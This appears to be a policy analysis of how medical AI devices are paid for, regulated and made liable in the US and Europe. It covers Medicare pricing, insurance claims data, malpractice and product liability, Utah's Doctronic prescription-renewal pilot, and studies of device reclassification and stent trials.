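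Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, software that analyzes photographs of the retina and reports, without a doctor interpreting them, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its maker had run a prospective trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 patients with analyzable results, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

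Few AI devices have evidence this good. The evidence also includes a small randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI exam at a clinic visit completed it, whereas only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. The trial did not show that the exams saved anyone's sight, which would take years to establish.

Autonomous AI eye screening for people with diabetes got a permanent billing code in 2021, and Medicare set a national price of about $45 the next year, but use stayed low. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims for the screening among about 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Some 38 million people in the country have diabetes. A later study of health records for nearly five million patients with diabetes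 found that fewer than one in a thousand had had the AI exam by the end of 2023.

The $45 fee is part of the explanation. If a clinic spends $12,000 a year on the camera and training, and keeps $20 of each fee after paying the AI company and a technician, it needs 600 exams a year to break even. A practice with 300 diabetic patients will never reach that number. CAD brought in less money per patient, but mammography centers already took the images and saw thousands of women a year. A higher fee would solve only some of the problem, because a primary care clinic also has to set up a new service, find a room for the camera and arrange appointments for people who test positive.

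The only other use of AI with more than 10,000 claims in the study by Wu and colleagues was the assessment of coronary artery disease, with 67,306. Most of these claims were for HeartFlow's software, which estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Medicare's outpatient price for it was $1,450.50 in 2018 and is $877.34 in 2026. HeartFlow, whose product had the most claims, was still growing after the study ended, and its revenue reached about $126 million in 2024.

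A British randomized trial of 1,400 patients found that using the HeartFlow test led to 22% fewer invasive examinations of the heart's arteries. It found no saving in total cost and no difference in heart attacks or other serious events. Avoiding an unpleasant procedure that carries some risk is a real benefit to patients, but a smaller one than the test's high price might suggest.

The claims data are a poor measure of medical AI use as a whole because they only include AI that has its own billing code. They leave out triage software, scanners with built-in AI and sepsis models. Billing is concentrated in a few products partly because few products have a code. Wu and colleagues also found more use in richer, urban areas and near academic medical centers, as we would expect if a tool is profitable only where there are many patients.

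### Medicare's rules for 2026 and 2027

CMS has set software prices case by case for years. In its outpatient rule for 2026, it asked for comments on a general policy (HFMA, *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary*, 2025). In July 2026 it proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) defines this as clinical software that uses algorithms to turn patient data into a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation.

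As a stopgap, CMS proposed to keep 2026 prices for another year for software it already paid for as a new technology, and to move a few other products into the same system. The price of HeartFlow's test would fall slightly, to $850.50. CMS promised a fuller plan the following year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). It also proposed to move payment for laboratory tests that consist only of an algorithm to the physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*), but the 2027 prices given here are those it proposed in July.

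Freezing prices makes sense because CMS's usual way of estimating costs works badly for software. CMS multiplies what hospitals charge for a service by a ratio of costs to charges. In the 2027 inpatient rule, the national average ratio for CT scans is 0.032. If CMS applied that ratio to a plaque analysis, a hospital would have to charge about $29,700 for the estimated cost to reach $950. The details differ for outpatient prices, but CMS still has to infer the cost of software from hospital bills. Neither the usual method nor the freeze depends on how well the software works.

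The inpatient rule makes a larger change. CMS has abolished the alternative pathway starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, so every applicant for an add-on payment will have to show substantial clinical improvement. ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that cardiologists were among those who objected. Most applicants had come to use the alternative pathway. For 2027, after withdrawals and rejections for ineligibility, 22 applications were still under consideration on that pathway and eight on the traditional one.

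This makes the add-on closer to a check on whether a product improves care. A company like Aidoc would have to show that flagging a scan improves diagnosis or treatment, and the English trial of chest X-ray prioritization suggests that faster reports may not be enough. Companies with a recent Breakthrough designation, such as Harrison.ai for its report-drafting software, can no longer use it to avoid this requirement.

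Some members of Congress want to make Medicare payment for new medical technology more predictable. The Health Tech Investment Act, a Senate bill introduced in April 2025, would guarantee FDA-authorized AI services a place in Medicare's new-technology payment system for at least five years. Another bill, the Ensuring Patient Access to Critical Breakthrough Products Act, would give Breakthrough devices four years of Medicare coverage while their makers collect evidence. The main argument for both is that companies can't raise money for a product when they don't know whether anyone will pay for it.

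Under the Senate bill, Medicare would rely on the FDA to judge whether a product benefits patients, which 510(k) clearance usually doesn't involve. A guaranteed fee would give hospitals a reason to use every cleared product that brought in more than it cost, including any cleared by mistake.

### Paying for results

CMS and the FDA are testing another approach in ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026. It pays organizations to manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, back pain and depression with the help of technology. CMS pays $360 for the first year of care for a patient with early heart or metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure. An organization gets the full amount only if enough of its patients reach a set target, such as a lower blood pressure. CMS doesn't pay separately for the software, so an organization has no reason to use a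 tool that adds cost without improving the measured result.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot is tied to ACCESS, so a company can earn money from a product the FDA has not yet authorized while collecting the data the agency will later want. This exposes patients to some risk, which is easier to justify for software that coaches people about their blood pressure than for software that reads emergency scans.

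Payment for results also has weaknesses. People often enroll when their blood pressure is unusually high, and many would have a lower reading a few months later even without treatment. Organizations may also seek out patients who are likely to improve. A comparison group would show how much of the improvement came from the treatment, but each organization is paid based on its own patients' readings.

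The method also needs a result that is common and quick to measure, such as blood pressure. For the head-scan software, the result that matters is whether patients with bleeds survive without disability. A community hospital has only about 60 bleeds a year, so most of the change in that result from one year to the next would be due to luck.

### Should payers wait for proof?

The case for paying only for AI with proven benefit rests largely on the history of computer-aided detection (CAD). Once payers began paying a fee for CAD, manufacturers and radiologists had nothing to gain from a study that might end it, and the payments continued for years after there was strong evidence against the software. A payer that refuses to pay until benefit is proven avoids this problem, and hospitals that believe in a product can still buy it.

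Companies reply that they can't show a product's benefit until it is in use, and that getting it into use takes money a firm with one product may not have. They are right about the cost, and waiting for proof in every case would favor large companies and probably keep some good products out of the hospitals with the least to spend.

But use alone does not produce evidence. Millions of women had mammograms with CAD, and we know how little it helped because a publicly funded network of registries had linked mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. Lehman and colleagues also needed facilities without the software for comparison, and they would have had none if payment had spread it everywhere by 2003.

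Medicare's "coverage with evidence development" could meet both objections. Under this policy, Medicare pays for a promising treatment only if patients take part in an approved study. For AI, CMS could pay a temporary fee to hospitals that randomly switch the software on or off each day, as in the English trial, and report what happened to the patients. The fee would end on a fixed date unless the results justified keeping it. A company with a good product would earn revenue during its trial, and Medicare would pay no fee for hospitals on days when their software was off.

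## Who pays when medical AI harms a patient, and is that risk priced?

A hospital that uses AI risks being sued over it. If courts made companies and hospitals pay for injuries from unsafe software, both would have a financial reason to avoid it, even where no regulator or payer had asked for evidence. Insurers could add to that incentive by charging more to cover riskier products.

### What a patient has to prove

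An injured patient in the United States can bring three kinds of claim, mostly under state law. All three require proof that the fault caused the injury.

| Claim | Against | What was wrong | Why software makes it harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The clinician | Care fell below the standard of a competent specialist | The clinician may have had no way to know that the output was unreliable for this patient |
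| Negligence | The hospital | It chose, installed or maintained the software carelessly | The fault may lie inside a model that the hospital can't inspect |
| Product liability | The maker | The design, manufacture or warnings were defective | Some courts don't treat software as a product, and the patient has to find the flaw |

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. In one Alabama case, a heart screening program gave a normal result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The doctors followed that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves.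 It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license agreement left final decisions to the doctors.

Claims against hospitals tend to be about poor maintenance. In one case, patients alleged that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence, which in many states avoids the damage caps and extra procedural steps that apply to malpractice.

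Claims against makers are the hardest to sustain. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. The patient has to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one. This could be close to impossible for the invented head-scan software. It catches 90% of bleeds when it works as its maker promised, so a single miss doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

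A visible fault is easier to prove. One court allowed a claim that a confusing screen in a hospital's ordering software had made doctors think they had scheduled something when they hadn't. Lawsuits, like injury reports, therefore seem better at revealing visible malfunctions than wrong predictions.

The law may be changing. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But Michelle Mello said in June 2026 that courts had not worked this out for medical AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). The Texas lawsuits over the TruDi surgical navigation system may be among the first to raise the question in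 court.

### The doctor who overrules the software

Using AI can also make a doctor easier to sue. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

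In the community hospital from the earlier example, the head-scan software raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones for every 1,000 scans. A radiologist who reads those scans perfectly still has to overrule it 98 times, and any of those decisions could look bad in court if the patient is later found to have had a bleed. More false alarms therefore add to the doctor's legal risk, but perhaps not to the software maker's. The doctor can reduce the risk by ordering more scans, but this costs money, worries patients and doesn't improve the software.

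Mock jurors don't hear a full trial, and real juries may be more careful. But researchers at Johns Hopkins also found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. People seem to blame the person who made the final decision, who can check the software's output but can't retrain it.

### Preemption protects very few AI devices

Federal law stops states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) involved a balloon catheter with premarket approval (PMA) that burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury verdict against the catheter's design would amount to a state safety requirement, so federal law preempted the claim. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, for example by making the device differently from the approved version.

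In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court reached the opposite result for a pacemaker part that had 510(k) clearance. It reasoned that clearance shows a device is equivalent to an older one, not that it is safe. It noted that the FDA then spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) and 1,200 reviewing a PMA.

Only about 1% of the entries on the FDA's list of AI devices came through premarket approval. The rest are mostly exposed to lawsuits, though specific FDA rules may block some claims. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the FDA's warning rules for tampons, a Class II device, blocked a claim that the warnings were inadequate. The special controls for AI triage software would probably block fewer claims, because they mainly require tests rather than a particular design.

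This division makes sense if a thorough review makes lawsuits unnecessary. Rogers's study of reclassified devices suggests that lawsuits can sometimes substitute for review. But a thorough review doesn't guarantee a useful product. The mammography software ImageChecker had premarket approval, yet it spread without improving accuracy. Because of that approval, a patient whose cancer it missed would have struggled to sue its maker over the design.

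### When does liability screen?

Liability screens out unsafe systems only if the expected damages fall on someone who can reduce the risk, and rise with that risk. Suppose that a hospital sees *n* bleeds a year, that its software misses a share *m* of them, that a share *k* of the misses leads to a payment, and that the average payment is *J*. The expected damages are

n × m × k × J

A community hospital has 60 bleeds a year. If one miss in 50 leads to a payment of $500,000, a tool that misses 10% of bleeds creates $60,000 a year in expected damages, and one that misses 20% creates $120,000. Suppose the worse tool is $30,000 cheaper. The table compares an insurer that charges for each tool's error rate with one that charges every hospital the average, when half of its hospitals use each tool. (All figures are invented and ignore the insurer's own costs.)

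| | Misses 10% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| License | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Premium that tracks errors | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$120,000** | **$150,000** |
| Flat premium | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$120,000** |

If the premium tracks errors, the hospital saves $30,000 by choosing the better tool, but a flat premium makes the worse tool $30,000 cheaper. If every hospital then chooses the worse tool, the insurer has to raise the flat premium to $120,000, and each hospital pays $150,000 in total. Each would have paid $120,000 if all had bought the better tool, but no hospital could achieve that by switching alone.

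Even a premium that tracks errors perfectly covers only the harm that leads to payments. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Suppose each missed bleed does $100,000 of harm on average. The worse tool does an extra $600,000 of harm a year but adds only $60,000 to the premium. A hospital would still save money by choosing the worse tool if that tool reduced its other costs by more than $60,000 a year.

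Insurers also can't learn error rates from one hospital's claims. The better tool would lead to a paid claim about once every eight years at this hospital, and the worse one about once every four. Across 100 such hospitals using each tool, an insurer would expect 12 paid claims a year from the first group and 24 from the second, a large enough difference to notice. But malpractice claims often take years to resolve, and by then the software may be several versions old. To price AI risk accurately, insurers therefore need test results more than claims data.

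Legal risk does less good when it is vague. Mello and Guha (2024) say in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* that uncertainty about who will be responsible could discourage hospitals from adopting AI. If hospitals can't tell which products are likely to get them sued, they may put off buying both good and bad ones.

### Companies too poor to pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that companies with few assets have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they have.

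Suppose a startup worth $5 million has a 1% chance each year of a fault that would cause $50 million of harm to patients. It could remove the risk by spending $200,000 a year on testing. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the testing is worthwhile. But the startup can lose only its $5 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and it saves money by skipping the tests.

The startup also has little reason to buy full insurance, since most of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid. A law could require insurance, but this helps only if the insurer checks whether companies have done the testing. If the insurer charges $500,000 and waives most of it for companies that have, the startup will test. If the insurer charges everyone the same, compulsory insurance removes even the startup's original $50,000 incentive to be careful.

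This matters for medical AI because so many of the companies are small, with a single authorized device.

### Contracts that move the bill

Contracts can also decide who pays. In the Alabama case, the license helped protect the developer. Such terms date back to at least 2009, when the researchers Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health record software. Under these clauses, the vendor was not responsible for errors in its product because clinicians were supposed to catch them.

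Mello and Guha argue that hospitals can now get better terms because many AI developers are competing for their business and for access to patient data. They suggest that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor installation or misuse. The contract could also require the developer to carry a minimum level of insurance. Without insurance, a startup that promises to cover the hospital's losses can pay only from its own assets, and it may go bankrupt, as one English trust's chest imaging supplier did.

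In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws that protect doctors when AI harms a patient despite being used as intended. According to Bettelheim, it also wants to require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Under its proposal, hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

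The last proposal fits the theory best, because a hospital that imposes a tool also chose it and can replace it. The general shield for doctors is harder to justify. The maker can retrain the head-scan software, but only the radiologist can look again at a scan that the software did not flag. A radiologist fully shielded from liability would have less reason to do so. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether using a product "as intended" includes checking its output.

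Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software LumineticsCore for people with diabetes, went further than most companies by voluntarily accepting liability. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues argued in 2020 that the creators of autonomous AI should be liable for harm from its diagnoses when clinics use it properly and for its authorized purpose. The company carries malpractice insurance to cover this liability. The clinic remains responsible for using the camera correctly and referring patients who test positive.

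It makes sense for the company to bear this risk, because a family doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph and so can't catch the software's mistakes. Buyers can also treat the promise to accept liability as a sign of quality, if the company intends to keep it, because keeping it costs less for the maker of a better product. A company whose software missed twice as many cases would expect to pay about twice as much. Triage companies can easily justify not making the same offer, since a radiologist still reads every scan.

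### Do insurers charge more for riskier AI?

There is little public sign that malpractice insurers price the risk of medical AI. US malpractice premiums normally depend on a doctor's specialty, location, amount of coverage and past claims. Of these, only past claims could reflect whether a radiologist uses good or bad triage software, and those claims may arrive years later.

Insurers are paying attention to AI, but that doesn't mean they price the risk of each product. Indigo, a malpractice insurer, asks in its guide for doctors, *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, which of them are "already in the crosshairs" when AI fails. Kaplan (2026), in *The precipice of real AI-driven change in health care*, considers what would happen to premiums if AI made medicine better. Rosanes (2026), in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*, reports a survey by the insurer Beazley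 that found that what executives fear differs from what drives claims.

Some insurers exclude AI instead. Verisk, a company whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, has drafted a broader AI exclusion for some other kinds of policy.

These exclusions may affect hospitals less than they seem to. A general liability policy covers accidents such as a visitor's fall, and insurers usually leave injuries from medical care to a separate malpractice policy. The head-scan software is also not generative AI. A company that sells a medical chatbot is more likely to lose coverage it needs. But an exclusion for all generative AI applies equally to the safest and most dangerous products, so it can't by itself separate them. It could do so indirectly if it drove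 companies to specialist insurers that test each product.

The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and a startup called Armilla began offering similar coverage through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess a model before insuring it, so insurers could in principle set premiums by error rate. Malpractice insurers would still need to link those error rates to injuries and lawsuits, and they have little data for this.

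Malpractice premiums have been rising since about 2019. The increase began before hospitals used generative AI, and insurers mainly blame large jury awards and the rising cost of lawsuits and medical care, so it is not evidence that they are pricing the risk of AI.

Some large hospital systems insure themselves, so they pay most of their own claims. This gives them a reason to choose safer software even if no outside insurer rewards them for it. They are also the hospitals most likely to test the software.

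### The AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah is the clearest test of whether an insurer can control which medical AI is used. The health technology company Doctronic has built an AI system to renew prescriptions, and says its malpractice policy explicitly covers the system (Medical Economics, 2026).

State law normally reserves prescription refills for licensed professionals. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can waive such rules for a limited time. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the company's system went live around the start of 2026. Utah can waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

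A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle. After the system checks pharmacy records, the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in health. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it has to pass complicated cases to a doctor. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

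The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the original terms. A doctor had to review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, doctors would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

This was a weak test, because 250 reviews across 190 drugs averages little more than one per drug. If most of the first patients had wanted blood pressure pills, the system could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own after doctors had checked hardly any of those renewals.

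On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the program's immediate suspension in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

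The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went out, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the call for suspension in May.

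The state later tightened the rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 renewals within each group of drugs before that group can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

This is a much better check, though it would still miss rare errors. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 100, there would be only an 8% chance that none appeared among 250. At one in 500, the chance would be 61%.

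Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

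Utah requires another company, Legion Health, to reach more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second (Utah Department of Commerce). Doctronic's original contract with the state set no such thresholds. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's test if the state counted agreement in the same way. But doctors often disagree with one another, and an early status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The report recorded no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit either.

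In June, one board member stressed liability and accountability at a meeting with the office (Utah Medical Board, 2026), and the board and the office have since set up a joint working group. Doctronic was still in the first phase in August. Its initial term ended in October, and any extension needed the office's approval. That month Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026).

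### Did Doctronic's insurer do any screening?

Nothing in Utah's published documents suggests that the insurer asked for safety changes, though it may have done so in private. The documents don't identify the insurer or the premium, or mention any test the insurer ran. The known safety changes came from the state, some of them after the medical board complained.

The policy may not have been hard to price so far, because a doctor approves every prescription renewal and the insurer is covering something close to an ordinary telehealth practice. The insurer's pricing would be more informative once the system acts without a doctor's approval. If the premium then rose more for blood thinners than for allergy pills, that would suggest the insurer had examined the risks.

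Utah does try to ensure that someone can pay. The October 2025 agreement preserved patients' right to sue but didn't mention malpractice insurance. The office's current rules require every company in the program to carry malpractice coverage for AI or self-insure, and forbid broad disclaimers of liability. A licensed doctor's name must also appear on each prescription. The state told the medical board that Doctronic's user terms had changed to clarify liability (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

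The option to self-insure is a weakness because a startup that insures itself against claims larger than its assets is in the position Shavell described, unless the state makes it set aside enough money. The original agreement also protected doctors whose only role was to be the named prescriber from professional discipline. Patients could still sue them, but the state licensing division had given up its usual means of making them check the system's work.

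### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against software companies. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless.

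The directive also addresses the difficulty of finding out how a model works. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker stays responsible for defects that its updates introduce and can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

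Under these rules, the license agreement in the Alabama case would not have protected the developer from a product liability claim. But a patient whose bleed the head-scan software missed could still lose. The court would ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and software that catches 90% of bleeds, as its maker stated, may well meet that standard. The directive would help the patient more if the software caught far fewer bleeds on that hospital's scanner, because the patient could demand the company's test results.

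National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

European device law also requires manufacturers to have enough financial coverage for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. This reduces Shavell's problem but does not ensure that anyone prices the risk correctly. The new directive applies only to products that reach the market after it takes effect, so insurers will set their first prices for it with almost no court decisions to guide them.

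## What happened when device rules were loosened or tightened?

The clearest test of whether FDA review keeps out unsafe AI would be to drop review for some types of AI device, keep it for similar ones and compare injuries. No such comparison seems to exist. But the FDA has moved dozens of other device types into lower risk classes, and for years Europe admitted high-risk devices on much less evidence than the United States required. Studies of these differences give the best available estimates of what device review achieves, though applying them to software takes some judgment.

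### Devices that moved to a lower class

Rogers studied two kinds of change. In the first, the FDA moved 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, so companies could sell new products with a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. In the second, it moved 56 types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I and stopped requiring a 510(k).

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because patents and injury reports were rising for many devices anyway. Rogers therefore compared the device types that moved with similar types that didn't. If T is the yearly number of patents for a type that moved and C the number for its comparison types, the estimated effect is

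(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose patents rise from 8 to 22 a year for a device type that moved and from 8 to 10 for its comparison types. The estimated effect is then 12 extra patents a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the move. Rogers found no sign that their patent trends differed in the decade before. The timing of the moves also had little to do with new technology. The FDA, for example, took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses.

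Rogers used three comparison groups and preferred the one matched on past patents, injuries and similar measures. The table shows results from that group, except for the price estimates, which compare procedures that cost about the same beforehand.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents a year | 8.3 before, then +11.6 | 16.5 before, then +10.4 (could be chance) |
| FDA submissions a year | 1.0 before, then +3.0 | No longer required |
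| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | About −27% |
| Hospitalization reports a year | 0.25 before, then +2.97 | 0.14 before, then −1.77 |
| Death reports a year | 0.08 before, then +0.89 (borderline) | 0.21 before, then −0.43 (borderline) |

Moving a device type from Class III to Class II brought in many more products. Patents rose by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. A company new to the FDA entered a typical device type about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years afterwards. Submissions from the companies with the least FDA experience rose by roughly 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

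Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after these moves. But hospitalization reports rose significantly relative to the matched devices, by almost three a year. The increase was about the same size relative to the other two comparison groups, but in those comparisons it could have been due to chance. Reports may have risen simply because more products meant more patients. Rogers had too little data on use to calculate injuries per patient, so it remains unclear whether these devices became more dangerous.

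Rogers reports that procedure prices fell by 32% for the devices that moved to Class I. The underlying estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. The estimate uses 15 device types that a language model linked to medical procedures. When professional medical coders made the links instead, the fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, but by how much is uncertain.

### Did the devices in Class I really become safer?

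The most surprising result is that injury reports fell after the FDA stopped reviewing devices. The estimated fall in hospitalization reports, 1.77 a year, is more than 12 times the number these devices had before the change. A count can't go below zero, so most of the estimated fall must come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices. Rogers describes the result as 61% to 71% fewer reports than there would otherwise have been.

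The FDA's injury database was growing quickly when the devices moved to Class I in 1996 and 1998. It began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler pointed out that there were very few reports before the change. Similar trends in those years are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened later without the change.

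Fiedler, of the Brookings Institution, also asked why the FDA had treated the matched devices differently. One answer is that it chose devices with good records. In 1998, for example, a device type qualified only if it had no reported deaths in the preceding years. Once manufacturers began sending reports, such devices might have had few in either class.

In Rogers's later version, serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell. For the 15 device types with data on use, reports per procedure fell at least as clearly as total reports. After about seven years, these devices began to have fewer recalls than the comparison devices, and the gap eventually reached about half the comparison group's average. These results make it unlikely that ending review for these devices did much harm, but they are weaker evidence that it made the devices safer.

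### Lawsuits and mature technology

One reason Rogers gives for why safety might improve with less review is that companies had more to fear from lawsuits. In the 1990s, 510(k) clearance often protected manufacturers against injury claims, and a device that moved to Class I lost that protection. Large companies should respond more strongly to this risk than small ones, which can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy.

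The data fit this prediction. Among publicly traded companies, the largest third became over 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. Smaller companies responded less, and their serious injury reports also fell less. The FDA provided another test in 2015, when it dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 device types, most of which no longer had much legal protection to lose. Rogers found no significant change in injuries or recalls involving these devices.

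But the timing of the earlier changes fits this explanation poorly. *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened that protection in 1996, so companies whose products stayed in Class II also became easier to sue. That should have narrowed the gap between the devices that moved and those that didn't.

The second reason is that engineers and regulators learn how a device fails, and a published standard can then require the right tests without an FDA reviewer looking at every new product. Rogers estimated that moving a device type from Class III to II harmed safety when the type was less than about 30 years old and improved it after that. For moves from Class II to I, the change came at about 63 years. Rogers counted age from the device type's first study, patent or FDA submission.

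These ages are rough. When Rogers used the number of serious injuries instead of their share of all reports, the link with age for moves to Class I could easily have been chance. By Rogers's count, more than 80% of Class III device types are over 30 years old, but that doesn't mean the FDA could safely move most of them. Fiedler thought the results for Class III were unlikely to apply widely, because the devices the FDA chose to move were very different from those it left in Class III.

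Rogers also estimates that moving a device type to a lower class brings about $53 million a year in benefits. That figure depends heavily on how much of a patent's value counts as a gain to society. Fiedler questioned the share used in the earlier version and asked whether it accounted for the cost of research.

### What doctors learned about heart stents

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied a riskier product, coronary stents, which are small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The United States requires premarket approval for stents, usually with large randomized trials. In Europe, private companies called notified bodies assess devices, and they accepted much smaller trials during the study period (2004 to 2013).

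| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in a product's trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |
| Products on sale at one time (average) | 11 | 39 |

Europeans therefore had far more choice. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, and the rest arrived there an average of ten months later. To find out whether the extra American evidence justified the smaller choice and the delay, Grennan and Town looked at how European doctors used stents. Some stents were in American trials while on sale in Europe, and cardiologists could follow the results at conferences.

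Doctors who are unsure how well a new stent works may change how much they use it whenever they hear good or bad news. Once they know how well it works, their use should become steadier, and it should also rise if they dislike risk. Use of the stents in American trials became steadier and rose, while use of the other stents did neither. The stents in trials seemed better from the start, but use of both groups varied about equally at first, so the later difference probably came from what doctors learned from the trials.

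European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them. Grennan and Town explain that nobody systematically linked the stent a patient received to what happened afterwards.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the whole market. Longer trials make doctors surer about their choices, but also delay products and raise costs, so fewer companies enter. The model combines these effects into a measure of total benefit to patients and producers, which they infer mostly from doctors' choices and from prices. Total benefit was highest with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best level, while Europe could have increased total benefit by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing.

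Europe also benefited from American trials that it hadn't required. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. The largest possible gain, 15% to 18%, came from a hypothetical system in which doctors learned as much from monitoring after sale as from a trial, and the monitoring cost nothing.

The study can't show what would happen without any safety review, because both regions required similar engineering and safety evidence. It covers a single product and leaves out how testing rules affect early research. Cardiologists who implant stents are a small group who follow new evidence closely, so trials may be less useful in fields where doctors don't read them.

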